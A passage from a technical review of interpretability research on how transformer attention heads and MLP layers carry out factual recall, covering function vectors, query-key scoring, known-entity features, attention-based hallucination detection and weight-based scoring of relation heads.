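where $A$ is the set of chosen heads. The researchers added this vector to the final token at layer 9 in a prompt that contained only the query word. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only words that the model could handle correctly with ten examples, and only one of the six tasks, country to capital, involves factual recall. The others are antonyms, capitalisation, translation, past tense and plurals.

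Todd and colleagues also tested whether a function vector is more than a list of likely answers. Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary often showed the right kind of answer, but a vector rebuilt from that information alone didn't reproduce the full effect. This is evidence that the final token carries more than the kind of answer, at least for few-shot prompts. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, by Hendel, Geva and Globerson, described a closely related representation in the same year.

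Later tests have found limits to this account. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the method from examples to written instructions and found that mostly different heads were important. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only when taken from the colon just before the answer. It also reports that they failed to trigger a task without examples in Google's Gemma 3 models.

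The choice of heads isn't unique either. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task differs from what would be expected from ordinary text. For one language task, only two of its top ten heads were also in Todd and colleagues' top ten, yet vectors from the new set did about as well or better. It is therefore safer to say that a small set of heads is enough to transfer a task than that one particular set is responsible for it.

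*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for heads whose output describes the task in words, and found more overlap between the heads identified with examples and those identified with instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 writes "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. On average, 73% of such heads for a task appeared with both kinds of prompt. The criterion is loose, since a head qualifies if a single task word is among its top ten tokens in a tenth of the prompts. But the heads also had a causal effect. Patching their average outputs into a prompt with only a country's name helped the model give the capital, while patching in the same heads' outputs from a prompt about currency had no comparable effect. Patching recovered from about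 10% to 90% of task performance, depending on the task.

### Selecting an attribute or transforming the subject

Once the relation is at the final token, it could produce the answer in two ways. In the selection account, which follows Geva and colleagues, the relation determines which attribute later heads read from the subject. In the other account, heads copy the subject's name to the final token, and a later MLP layer turns the name into the answer. For "the capital of Poland is", the heads would write "Warsaw" in the first case and "Poland" in the second.

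The evidence for selection comes mainly from the attention extraction events in GPT-2 and GPT-J, since an MLP layer doesn't have to produce an attribute that attention has already written. Yang and colleagues propose that the heads that represent the task guide other heads that retrieve the answer. They found that the task heads activate more strongly on prompts the model answers correctly than on those it gets wrong, and that amplifying these heads' output corrected some of the wrong answers. This shows that the task signal affects the answer, but a stronger signal could also help an MLP layer that applies the relation.

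Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, give the clearest example of the alternative. They used vocabulary projection to follow the final token through the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. "Poland" ranked first from layer 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19, when the MLP layer added its output.

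The researchers then tested whether that output was specific to Poland. They saved the vector that MLP layer 19 had added and used it to replace the outputs of the model's last few MLP layers on a new prompt. The prompt repeated the unrelated words "table mug free China", so "China" was the natural next word and nothing suggested capitals. With the saved vector in place, the model predicted "Beijing". The vector therefore seems to mean something like "move from a country to its capital", whichever country is present. Word embeddings in older language models have a similar regularity. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) showed that the vector for "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" is close to the vector for "smallest".

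Over all the countries, the vector moved the correct capital from about tenth place to about third, and it put the capital first in 21.3% of cases. It had almost no effect in about 37% of cases, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to the model's weak knowledge of less common countries. In GPT-J, the same procedure worked only weakly for capitals.

They also removed MLP layers from several models, starting at the top. Accuracy fell much faster when the model had to recall a capital than when the prompt already stated it. Upper MLP layers are therefore important for recall, but the removal affected every position, so some of the damage may have occurred at the subject rather than at the final token.

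Lv and colleagues add detail on how an MLP layer could make this change in GPT-2 small. Projecting MLP layer 10's output onto the vocabulary favoured neither the country nor the capital. They used linear regression to split the output into multiples of what the layer had received and a remainder that the layer had added. In the plane containing the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital, the remainder pointed from the country towards the capital with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.361 for the layer's whole output. A high similarity is easier to reach in a plane than in the full space. The capitals may also be a particularly favourable case, since the similarity for products and their developers was only 0.635.

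A fixed vector from country to capital also can't be the general mechanism. Merullo and colleagues saw the subject's name rise and then give way to the answer only for one-to-one relations, not for a country's language or a person's nationality, where many subjects share an answer. But Wang and colleagues' transplants worked about as well for languages (85.5%) and sports (82.3%) as for capitals. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that the relation at the final token often doesn't work by adding a fixed vector to the subject's name.

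The two mechanisms may well coexist. Merullo and colleagues speculate that when the model can't enrich the subject first, heads copy the subject's plain name and the MLP layers apply the relation later. In GPT-2 small, a single head takes part in both mechanisms.

Path patching could separate the accounts, which the transplant experiments can't do because the inserted vector reaches both the heads and the MLP layers above it. Starting from "Beats Music is owned by", a researcher could pass the relation from "Beats Music was launched in" only to the queries of the upper heads at the final token, and keep the old relation in the input to the MLP layers. If the relation selects what the heads read, the answer should move from "Apple" towards a year. In a second run, the researcher would hold the heads' attention fixed and change the relation only in the input to the MLP layers. A move towards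 a year would then favour the account in which those layers apply the relation. The result could differ between relations, so the test would need to cover more than capitals.

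## How a head finds the subject: queries, keys and unknown entities

If the relation reaches only the queries of the upper heads, it can change the answer only by changing where those heads attend and how strongly. The QK matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, so a head's score for position $i$ before the softmax is a dot product:

$$s_i = \frac{(x_N W_Q) \cdot (x_i W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

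The query is $x_N W_Q$, and the key at position $i$ is $x_i W_K$. In "Beats Music is owned by", the query comes from "by", and each of the five positions has a key. By the middle layers, the vector at "by" contains information about ownership, and the vector at "Music" may encode that Beats Music is a company. If a head's QK matrix gives a large positive product for that pair, the head attends to "Music" when the relation is ownership. For another relation, the same key may get a low score. The attribute, "Apple", needn't affect the score, because the head reads it through its OV matrix.

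The softmax makes the positions compete. The ratio between two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = e^{\,s_i - s_j}$$

If a head gives "Beats" and "Music" a score of 3 each and the other three positions a score of 0, "Music" receives 47% of the attention. Raising only the score for "Beats" to 5 reduces that share to 12%. Low attention to the last subject token can therefore mean that its key matches the query poorly, or that another position has a higher score. That other position is often the first token, where heads tend to put attention they don't place elsewhere.

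### Which features produce the score

To find out what a head responds to, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to split both vectors into features and multiply out the product. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score as a sum over pairs of features, which in the notation used here is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_a \sum_b z_a \, y_b \; f_a W_{QK} f_b^{\top} + \text{bias terms}$$

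where $z_a$ is the activation of feature $a$ at the final token, $y_b$ is the activation of feature $b$ at position $i$, and $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the features' directions. Some of the bias terms combine a constant part of the query with a feature of the key. They give a head a tendency to attend to certain positions whatever the question is. Other bias terms add the same amount at every position, so the softmax cancels them.

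Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer, Anthropic. Their clearest example of a relation in the query involves antonyms rather than facts. The prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (large). A few heads carry the information from "petit" to the final token, and features for "opposite" in the query help raise those heads' attention scores. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to predict synonyms such as "faible" instead.

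*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a similar prompt about the opposite of "large" and reports that it agrees with this result. However, it finds the "opposite" features mainly in the keys, while the queries depend on features related to brackets. This is possible because "opposite" comes before "large" in the prompt, so the position of "large" can already contain the relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the relation comes after the subject, so the causal mask keeps it out of the subject's keys and it can affect the score only through the query.

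In Kamath and colleagues' paper, the example closest to factual recall is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the attention score in these heads, and pairing it with "red" lowers it. Other heads attend when the colour doesn't fit, and the effects are reversed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of both groups was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the colour of bananas and then compared it with the prompt. Some knowledge about bananas therefore seems to affect the answer through the QK matrix, but the model is checking a stated attribute, not producing a missing one.

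They also examined a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Some heads attended to the right option because its key contained a "correct answer" feature. These heads tended to attend to that feature in general, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. The researchers could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct part of the relevant information.

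The examples from other recent methods are so far less closely related to factual recall. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces in which queries and keys match, and studies them in heads that filter items by category and in the binding of items in a prompt. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) traces feature pairs in a two-layer model, but recovers only a circuit for continuing repeated text.

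All these methods explain scores more directly than they explain attention. A position can lose attention because of a feature elsewhere in the prompt, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such effects. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use, also make the score depend on the distance between positions, so the features alone don't determine it.

### Attention to the subject predicts factual errors

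In *Attention Satisfies* (2023), Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked whether a model attends less to the subject when it gets a fact wrong. They treated each question as a set of constraints on the answer. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in", the constraint is the player's name. Other questions had two constraints, such as a book's author and its period of publication. They collected over 40,000 prompts in ten datasets and tested the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

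They recorded how strongly each head attended from the final token to the constraint. For names of several tokens they took the highest weight, because the last token isn't always the important one. For "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, the attention went mostly to "Oubre". A logistic regression then predicted from these weights whether the answer would be correct:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\!\left( \sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h} \, A^{\ell,h}_{C,N} + b \right)$$

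Here $A^{\ell,h}_{C,N}$ is the attention from the final token to the constraint $C$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The table shows AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter model on questions with one constraint. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, and popularity is the number of links on the subject's Wikidata page.

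| Question | Attention | Confidence | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's year of birth | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Film's director | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Song's performer | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |
| Person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | – |

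Attention weights help predict whether the model is correct, but usually no better than the model's confidence does. In the two smaller models, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as weights from all layers. The score of 0.98 for mother tongue is surprisingly high, possibly because the regression, which has 5,120 weights to work with in this model, partly learned which kinds of names the model gets wrong.

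Popularity could also explain part of the result. Models know more about famous subjects, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a player's popularity from the attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. Attention was a better predictor than popularity for film directors, but only barely better for football teams. Their evidence is correlational, and they left experiments that change the attention to future work.

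Later studies confirm that attention differs between correct and wrong answers, but they do not always find that the difference lies in attention to the subject. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) finds that some heads' attention to the preceding token, as the model writes its answer, helps detect hallucinations. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) finds heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that often attend strongly to the first token when an answer is unsupported. Many of these heads normally copy text from the prompt, so they may attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy.

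*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) argues that earlier attention-based detectors implicitly measure attention sinks, the positions that collect a disproportionate share of attention. This is compatible with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' finding, because attention that goes to a sink can't go to the subject. The attention weights alone can't show whether the subject's score fell or the sink's score rose.

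*HaloProbe* (2026) examines a similar signal in models that describe images, the difference in image attention between real and hallucinated objects. It reports that this difference largely disappears when first mentions of an object are compared only with first mentions, and repeated mentions only with repeated ones. The result may not apply to factual recall, but it shows that a signal can predict errors without measuring their cause.

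### Directions for known and unknown entities

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) investigates why attention differs between subjects by looking for a signal at the last subject token that shows whether the model knows the subject. The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 for several attributes of each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

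They then used sparse autoencoders to split the vector at the entity's last token into features. For each feature they calculated how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of entities on which the feature is active. For unknown entities they reversed the subtraction. To find a general signal, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, and excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

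The features are informative but far from perfect. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma was active 53% of the time and the known-entity feature 6%. The researchers also checked whether the features simply track how predictable a name's tokens are. Across ordinary text, the correlation with token probability was never above 0.07. This is only limited evidence against that explanation, because each Gemma feature is inactive on about 99% of tokens, which makes a high correlation difficult to obtain. Tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature were somewhat less predictable than average.

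Next, they used activation patching to locate the heads that extract attributes. They copied head outputs at the final token from a prompt about a known entity into one about an unknown entity. Two important extraction heads in the smaller model were head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, their outputs favour words such as "Raptors" and "NBA". Both heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones.

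Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect this attention by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction $d$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the vector at the entity's last token. If no layer between the addition and the head altered the result, and layer normalisation had no effect, the score for that position would change by

$$\Delta s = \alpha \, \frac{x_N \, W_{QK} \, d^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

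A change of $-1$ would lower an attention weight of 50% to about 27%. As expected, adding the unknown-entity direction to known entities reduced the attention they received, and adding the known-entity direction to unknown entities increased it. The effect was strongest in the extraction heads.

Any large addition to the vector might disturb attention, so the researchers also added random directions of the same size and the directions of random features. They compared each entity direction with ten random features on 100 prompts, averaging over the heads in later layers. The table shows the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the entity direction had a significantly larger effect with the expected sign.

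| Model | Known-entity direction raises attention | Unknown-entity direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the larger Gemma, the best unknown-entity feature had little specific effect, but the second-best passed nine of ten comparisons. The results support a causal link from these directions to attention in three models. They don't show that the directions act only on the extraction heads, or that the change in attention changes the attribute the model recalls.

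### Does the model use these directions?

Ferrando and colleagues also steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma, which sometimes declines to answer questions about entities it doesn't know. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of 100 such questions, whereas adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. Preventing every layer from writing in the unknown-entity direction made refusals much less common. Adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals in Llama.

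They used strengths of 400 to 550 for refusals, about twice the length of the vector they were changing. For the attention comparisons, they used 100 on the Gemma models, which is still a large change. Steering can also have erratic effects. When asked where the little-known player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, called him a soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600.

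Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features at values that occur on real prompts. They took a question about a known entity, set the feature to the value it has for a matched unknown entity, and measured how much of the normal difference in behaviour this reproduced:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\,\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

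Here $c_0$ is the question about the known entity, $Z_0$ is the feature's value for that question, and $Z_1$ is its value for the unknown entity. $Y$ measures whether the model declines to answer, and $\Delta_{\text{nat}}$ is the normal difference between the two kinds of question. A result of 1 would mean the feature's value is enough to reproduce the whole difference.

For both features the result was only a small fraction of that, even though strong steering with the unknown-entity direction worked as Ferrando and colleagues had reported. In another test, the prompt used a rare alias for a known entity. Setting the known-entity feature to its value for the common name didn't restore the higher accuracy seen with the common name. The method did detect an effect for a separate direction that controls refusals, so it can pick up at least some effects.

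Che and Li measured refusals and accuracy, not attention, so their results don't contradict the comparisons in the table above. But the results make it doubtful that either feature alone explains why extraction heads attend less to unknown entities. The model may spread the information over many features. Che and Li also calculated a broader direction from the average difference between known and unknown entities. Adding it to known entities reproduced much of the refusal behaviour in Llama, but subtracting it from unknown entities had little effect, which suggests that the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour.

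### Low attention as a symptom or a cause

Low attention to the subject would predict errors in two cases. In the first, the model never learned where a player was born, so the vector at the player's name doesn't contain the birthplace and more attention to it wouldn't help. In the second, the vector does contain the birthplace, but the extraction heads attend elsewhere, so low attention causes the error.

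The unknown entities in Ferrando and colleagues' study are probably mostly of the first kind, since the model got every tested attribute wrong. This limits what steering can achieve. When the researchers added the known-entity direction to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the chat model made up an answer instead of declining to give one.

Attention knockout in GPT-2 and GPT-J shows that blocking attention to the subject can make a model lose a correct answer, and the banana experiment shows that changing only the queries can reverse an answer. Neither shows how often low attention causes errors on ordinary prompts. To measure that, researchers could take questions a model answers correctly and replace only the subject's keys in the extraction heads with those of an unknown subject. The OV matrices would still read the original subject, so any new errors would come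 from the change in attention. Researchers would also need to hold the attention of other heads fixed. When Kamath and colleagues changed the attention of selected heads in an experiment on repeated names, they had to change more than twice as many heads when the other heads' attention could change in response, probably because later heads compensated.

Low attention to the subject cannot explain errors that occur when that attention is strong, such as the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied. In these cases, the extraction heads may attend to the right position but still promote the wrong attribute. Existing detectors had AUROC scores of only 0.48 to 0.69 for such errors in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for wrong answers that depended less on the subject. Among the most popular subjects, associated hallucinations made up 14% of all answers and other wrong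 answers 34%, so nearly a third of the errors were the hard-to-detect kind.

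## What a head writes: countries, capitals and the output-value matrix

Attention weights show where an extraction head reads, but not what it adds to the final token. Existing methods for finding retrieval heads mostly measure these weights. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that measuring them is enough to find heads that copy a word from the prompt, but misses heads whose OV matrix transforms what they read. For example, a head may attend to "France" and promote "Paris".

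### The token-to-token matrix

The OV matrix is hard to interpret directly because its rows and columns correspond to coordinates of the residual stream. Multiplying it by the embeddings on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to words.

Suppose a head puts all its attention on "France", and the vector there is still the token's embedding, $e_{\text{France}}$. The head then writes $e_{\text{France}} W_{OV}$. Multiplying this by the unembedding column for "Paris" gives the head's direct effect on that token's logit:

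$$M_{\text{France},\,\text{Paris}} = e_{\text{France}} \, W_{OV} \, W_U[:,\text{Paris}]$$

Doing the same for every pair of tokens gives the whole matrix:

$$M = W_E \, W_{OV} \, W_U$$

Here $W_E$ contains the embeddings, with one row per token. The row of $M$ for "France" shows how much the head raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary when it reads "France". If the head copies tokens, $M$ has large values on the diagonal, while a head that maps countries to capitals gives large values where the row for "France" meets the column for "Paris" and the row for "Egypt" meets the column for "Cairo". Elhage and colleagues introduced this matrix, which researchers can calculate from the weights without running the model.

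The calculation needs the full OV matrix, which is the product of a value matrix and an output matrix. *VISIT* (2023) compared the tokens favoured by heads with those favoured by other parts of the model. It found no relationship when it left out the output matrix. When it included that matrix, the two sets agreed more in deeper layers, except for a drop in the last layers.

### An example with numbers

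In a real prompt, an extraction head reads a vector that earlier layers have enriched. As an invented example, suppose the vector at "France" contains a direction $p$ for "the capital is Paris" with strength 3, and a direction $f$ for "the language is French" with strength 2:

$$x_{\text{France}} = 3p + 2f + \text{other information}$$

Suppose also that the head's OV matrix turns each unit of $p$ into 1.5 logits for "Paris" and each unit of $f$ into 0.1 logits for "French", and that nothing else in the vector affects these two tokens. If the final token gives "France" an attention weight of 0.8, the head adds

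$$\text{Paris: } 0.8 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 3.6 \qquad\quad \text{French: } 0.8 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.16$$

If later layers and layer normalisation changed nothing, this would multiply the odds of "Paris" against "French" by $e^{3.44}$, or about 31.

When the question is about the language instead, the head's attention weight can fall, but the head will still add more to "Paris" than to "French". At an attention weight of 0.1, it would add 0.45 to "Paris" and 0.02 to "French". To answer "French", the model could use another head with the gains reversed, 0.1 for the capital and 1.5 for the language. At an attention weight of 0.8, that head would add 0.24 to "Paris" and 2.4 to "French".

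In this example, earlier layers have already recalled the capital, and the head only translates it into a form that raises the right logit. A head that stores the fact itself could produce the same output. Suppose the vector contains nothing about Paris, only a direction with strength 4 that identifies the country as France. If the OV matrix turns each unit of that direction into 1.125 logits for "Paris", the head again adds $0.8 \times 4 \times 1.125 = 3.6$. The link between France and Paris is then in the head's own weights. Measuring the head's output therefore can't show whether the head stores the fact or translates it.

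### Subject-attribute mappings in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues concluded that attention heads often store such links. They examined extraction events, which are layers whose attention output at the final token ranks the answer first. They counted a match if a head's token-to-token matrix had the answer among the top ten tokens in the row for any of the subject's tokens. At least one head had a match for 30.2% of these events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. The GPT-2 matches came from 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

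Head 3 in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple", "Macintosh" and "MacBook". Seven heads extracted the attribute in at least 10% of the prompts, and the strongest entries in their matrices include hundreds of associations. One of these heads links "Korean" to "Seoul", "Haiti" to "Haitian" and "Israel" to "Hebrew", so it covers capitals, nationalities and languages. Such a head could promote several attributes of a subject whatever the question, as subject heads do in additive accounts of recall.

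The test is lenient in some ways, since one match is enough and, in GPT-2, a four-token name and a layer of 25 heads give 1,000 places in the top-ten lists. Geva and colleagues don't report how often an attribute of some other subject would pass the same test. Some matches also come from part of the name rather than from a fact about the subject. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, the match was between "van" and "Amsterdam", and anyone with "van" in their name would get the same match. Another of the seven frequent heads links "Sven" to "Swedish" and the Turkish name ending "oglu" to "Turkish". These links may produce correct answers, but they resemble the name-based shortcuts that Saynova and colleagues found in the same GPT-2 prompts.

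The test can also miss links. A head in layer 37 reads a vector that 36 layers have changed, not the original embedding of "iPod", so Geva and colleagues call their method an approximation. About 70% of the extraction events in GPT-2 had no match. In those cases, the head may have translated an attribute that earlier layers wrote, or it may have stored a link that doesn't show up in the plain embeddings.

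### Scoring every head for a relation

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed this idea into a method called MAPS, which scores every head in a model for a chosen relation. They collected pairs of single tokens for 20 relations. Some relations are factual, such as country to capital, and others involve grammar, translation or simple operations such as finding a word's first letter. The relation score of a head is the share of pairs for which the target is among the top $k$ tokens in the source's row:

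$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\, t \in \text{top}_k(m_s) \,\right]$$

where $D_R$ is the set of pairs for relation $R$ and $m_s$ is the row of $M$ for source token $s$. For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary.

A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for 43 of the country-capital pairs, so a head needs at least seven capitals in its top-ten lists. A head can therefore pass while missing most of the capitals, but chance rarely produces even that score. Elhelo and Geva applied the method to random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones, and none passed for any relation in five of the six models. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 trained heads.

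The best heads score far above 15%. One head in GPT-2 XL has 98% of the capitals in its top-ten lists, and the best heads in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of openly released models, have 97%. The best score is 87% in Llama-3.1 70B but only 49% in Llama-3.1 8B. The sixth model is Microsoft's Phi-2. The method also finds heads that suppress capitals, with the capital among the tokens they lower most. GPT-2 XL has 19 of these and 60 that promote capitals.

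The name of a relation often describes only part of what a head does. Of the heads in GPT-2 XL that pass for any relation, 38% pass for relations from more than one category. Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to describe the most prominent mappings of each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and it identified a pattern for 62% of the heads. One head in Pythia maps "retinal" to "eye" and "ACL" to "knee". Another maps "Roosevelt" to "1943" and "Napoleon" to "1800", which looks more like a general association between people and their period than a single relation such as year of birth. When people checked a sample of the descriptions, their judgments of whether there was a pattern matched GPT-4o's in 80% of cases.

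### Weights compared with outputs

To check the scores, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about France" and projected each head's output at the last position onto the vocabulary. They counted how often the target was among the top tokens and compared that frequency with the score computed from the weights. The table shows the correlation across heads in Llama-3.1 8B for the five factual relations, and the highest relation score of any head. The last column is for runs in which the subject's position could attend only to itself.

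| Relation | Best relation score | Correlation, normal attention | Correlation, attention only to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Object to category | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Product to company | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Occupation to workplace | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

No head in this model maps many occupations to workplaces (such as "chef" to "kitchen"), so there is little for the score to predict, and the low correlations don't necessarily mean that the method misjudges heads. In GPT-2 XL, the best head scores 0.65 for product to company, and the correlation for that relation is 0.91 with normal attention.

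None of the prompts contains a question, and Elhelo and Geva say they measured at the subject's own position. The comparison therefore tests whether the weights predict what the head writes when it reads the subject, but not whether the model uses the head to answer a question, which also depends on attention. For example, head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small scores 0.88 for copying names. It copied 23% of the names in the prompt about a document, but 92% when the prompt gave examples of names being repeated.

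### Removing the heads that score highest for capitals

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is" and removed selected heads by setting their outputs to zero at the final token. They removed the heads that scored highest for capitals first, and stopped when accuracy reached zero, no heads with a positive score remained, or they reached a fixed limit. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads and averaged the results over five random selections. They also tested the model on control tasks with the capital heads removed.

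| Model | Heads with a score of at least 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing capital heads | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after removing capital heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 60 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26 | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Pythia 12B | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
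| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |

The paper's main result is that disabling 75 heads in Pythia 12B reduced accuracy from 0.97 to 0.00. Only 31 of those heads meet the paper's own criterion for implementing the relation, and the other 44 scored below 15%. The experiment therefore shows that ranking heads by their weights can find ones the model needs for capitals, but it doesn't show that a small group of specialised heads is solely responsible for them.

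The comparison with random heads rules out general damage from removing 75 heads. A stricter comparison would draw the random heads from the same layers, because the heads that meet the criterion for a relation are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The control tasks partly make up for this, since they are run with the same heads removed. However, a relation could serve as a control only if it shared fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads, and in Pythia 12B only two relations qualified. This limit excludes the tasks most likely to be affected, so the controls can't show whether the model also lost other facts about countries.

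Results for other facts were more mixed. The relation closest to "Beats Music is owned by" is product to company, where the model must name a product's maker. Removing 73 heads lowered accuracy on it from 0.40 to 0.08 in GPT-2 XL. But accuracy fell only from 0.54 to 0.51 in Llama-3.1 8B, with 12 heads removed, and from 0.67 to 0.64 in Llama-3.1 70B, with 59 heads removed. Removing 133 heads for country to language in the 70B model lowered accuracy from 0.96 to 0.90. Other heads or MLP layers may promote these answers, or the token-to-token matrix may fail to identify the heads that matter.

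The removal test also doesn't show that the heads write the capital. In GPT-2 Medium, MAPS found that many heads known for copying names also pass the threshold for capitals. Removing such a head would stop both "Poland" and "Warsaw" from reaching the final token. Merullo and colleagues found that an MLP layer in this model can turn the country's name into its capital, which it couldn't do if the name never arrived. Accuracy could therefore drop either because the heads write capitals or because they deliver the country's name to an MLP layer.

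### Can a head store many facts?

One objection to storage is that a single head seems too small. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes, the OV matrix has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but its rank is only the head's internal size. In GPT-2 XL, these sizes are 1,600 and 64. Everything the head reads therefore passes through 64 numbers, which might suggest that it can store only about 64 facts.

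Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that the limit can be much higher. They start with a matrix that adds up one term for each fact. For countries $s$ with capitals $c(s)$, it is

$$W = \sum_s e_s^{\top} \, u_{c(s)}^{\top}$$

where $e_s$ is the country's embedding and $u_{c(s)}$ is the capital's unembedding column. Multiplying the embedding of "France" by this matrix gives

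$$e_{\text{France}} W = (e_{\text{France}} \cdot e_{\text{France}}) \, u_{\text{Paris}}^{\top} + \sum_{s \neq \text{France}} (e_{\text{France}} \cdot e_s) \, u_{c(s)}^{\top}$$

If the embeddings are random unit vectors, the term for "Paris" has a weight of 1. Every other capital gets a small weight, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. "Paris" therefore gets the highest logit as long as these small terms don't add up to too much. The facts share the same dimensions, so there can be many more facts than dimensions.

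A rank-$m$ version of this matrix in $d$ dimensions can store on the order of $m \times d$ facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a head in GPT-2 XL, that is $64 \times 1600$, or about 100,000, though the logarithmic factors could reduce this considerably. The proof assumes that each subject has a different answer, which is true of capitals but not of languages or sports. When subjects share answers, the capacity of this kind of matrix may be as low as $d$. The proof also assumes random embeddings, but trained embeddings aren't random, and a real head may have other functions. So a head's low rank doesn't rule out storing facts, but the proof doesn't show that trained heads do.

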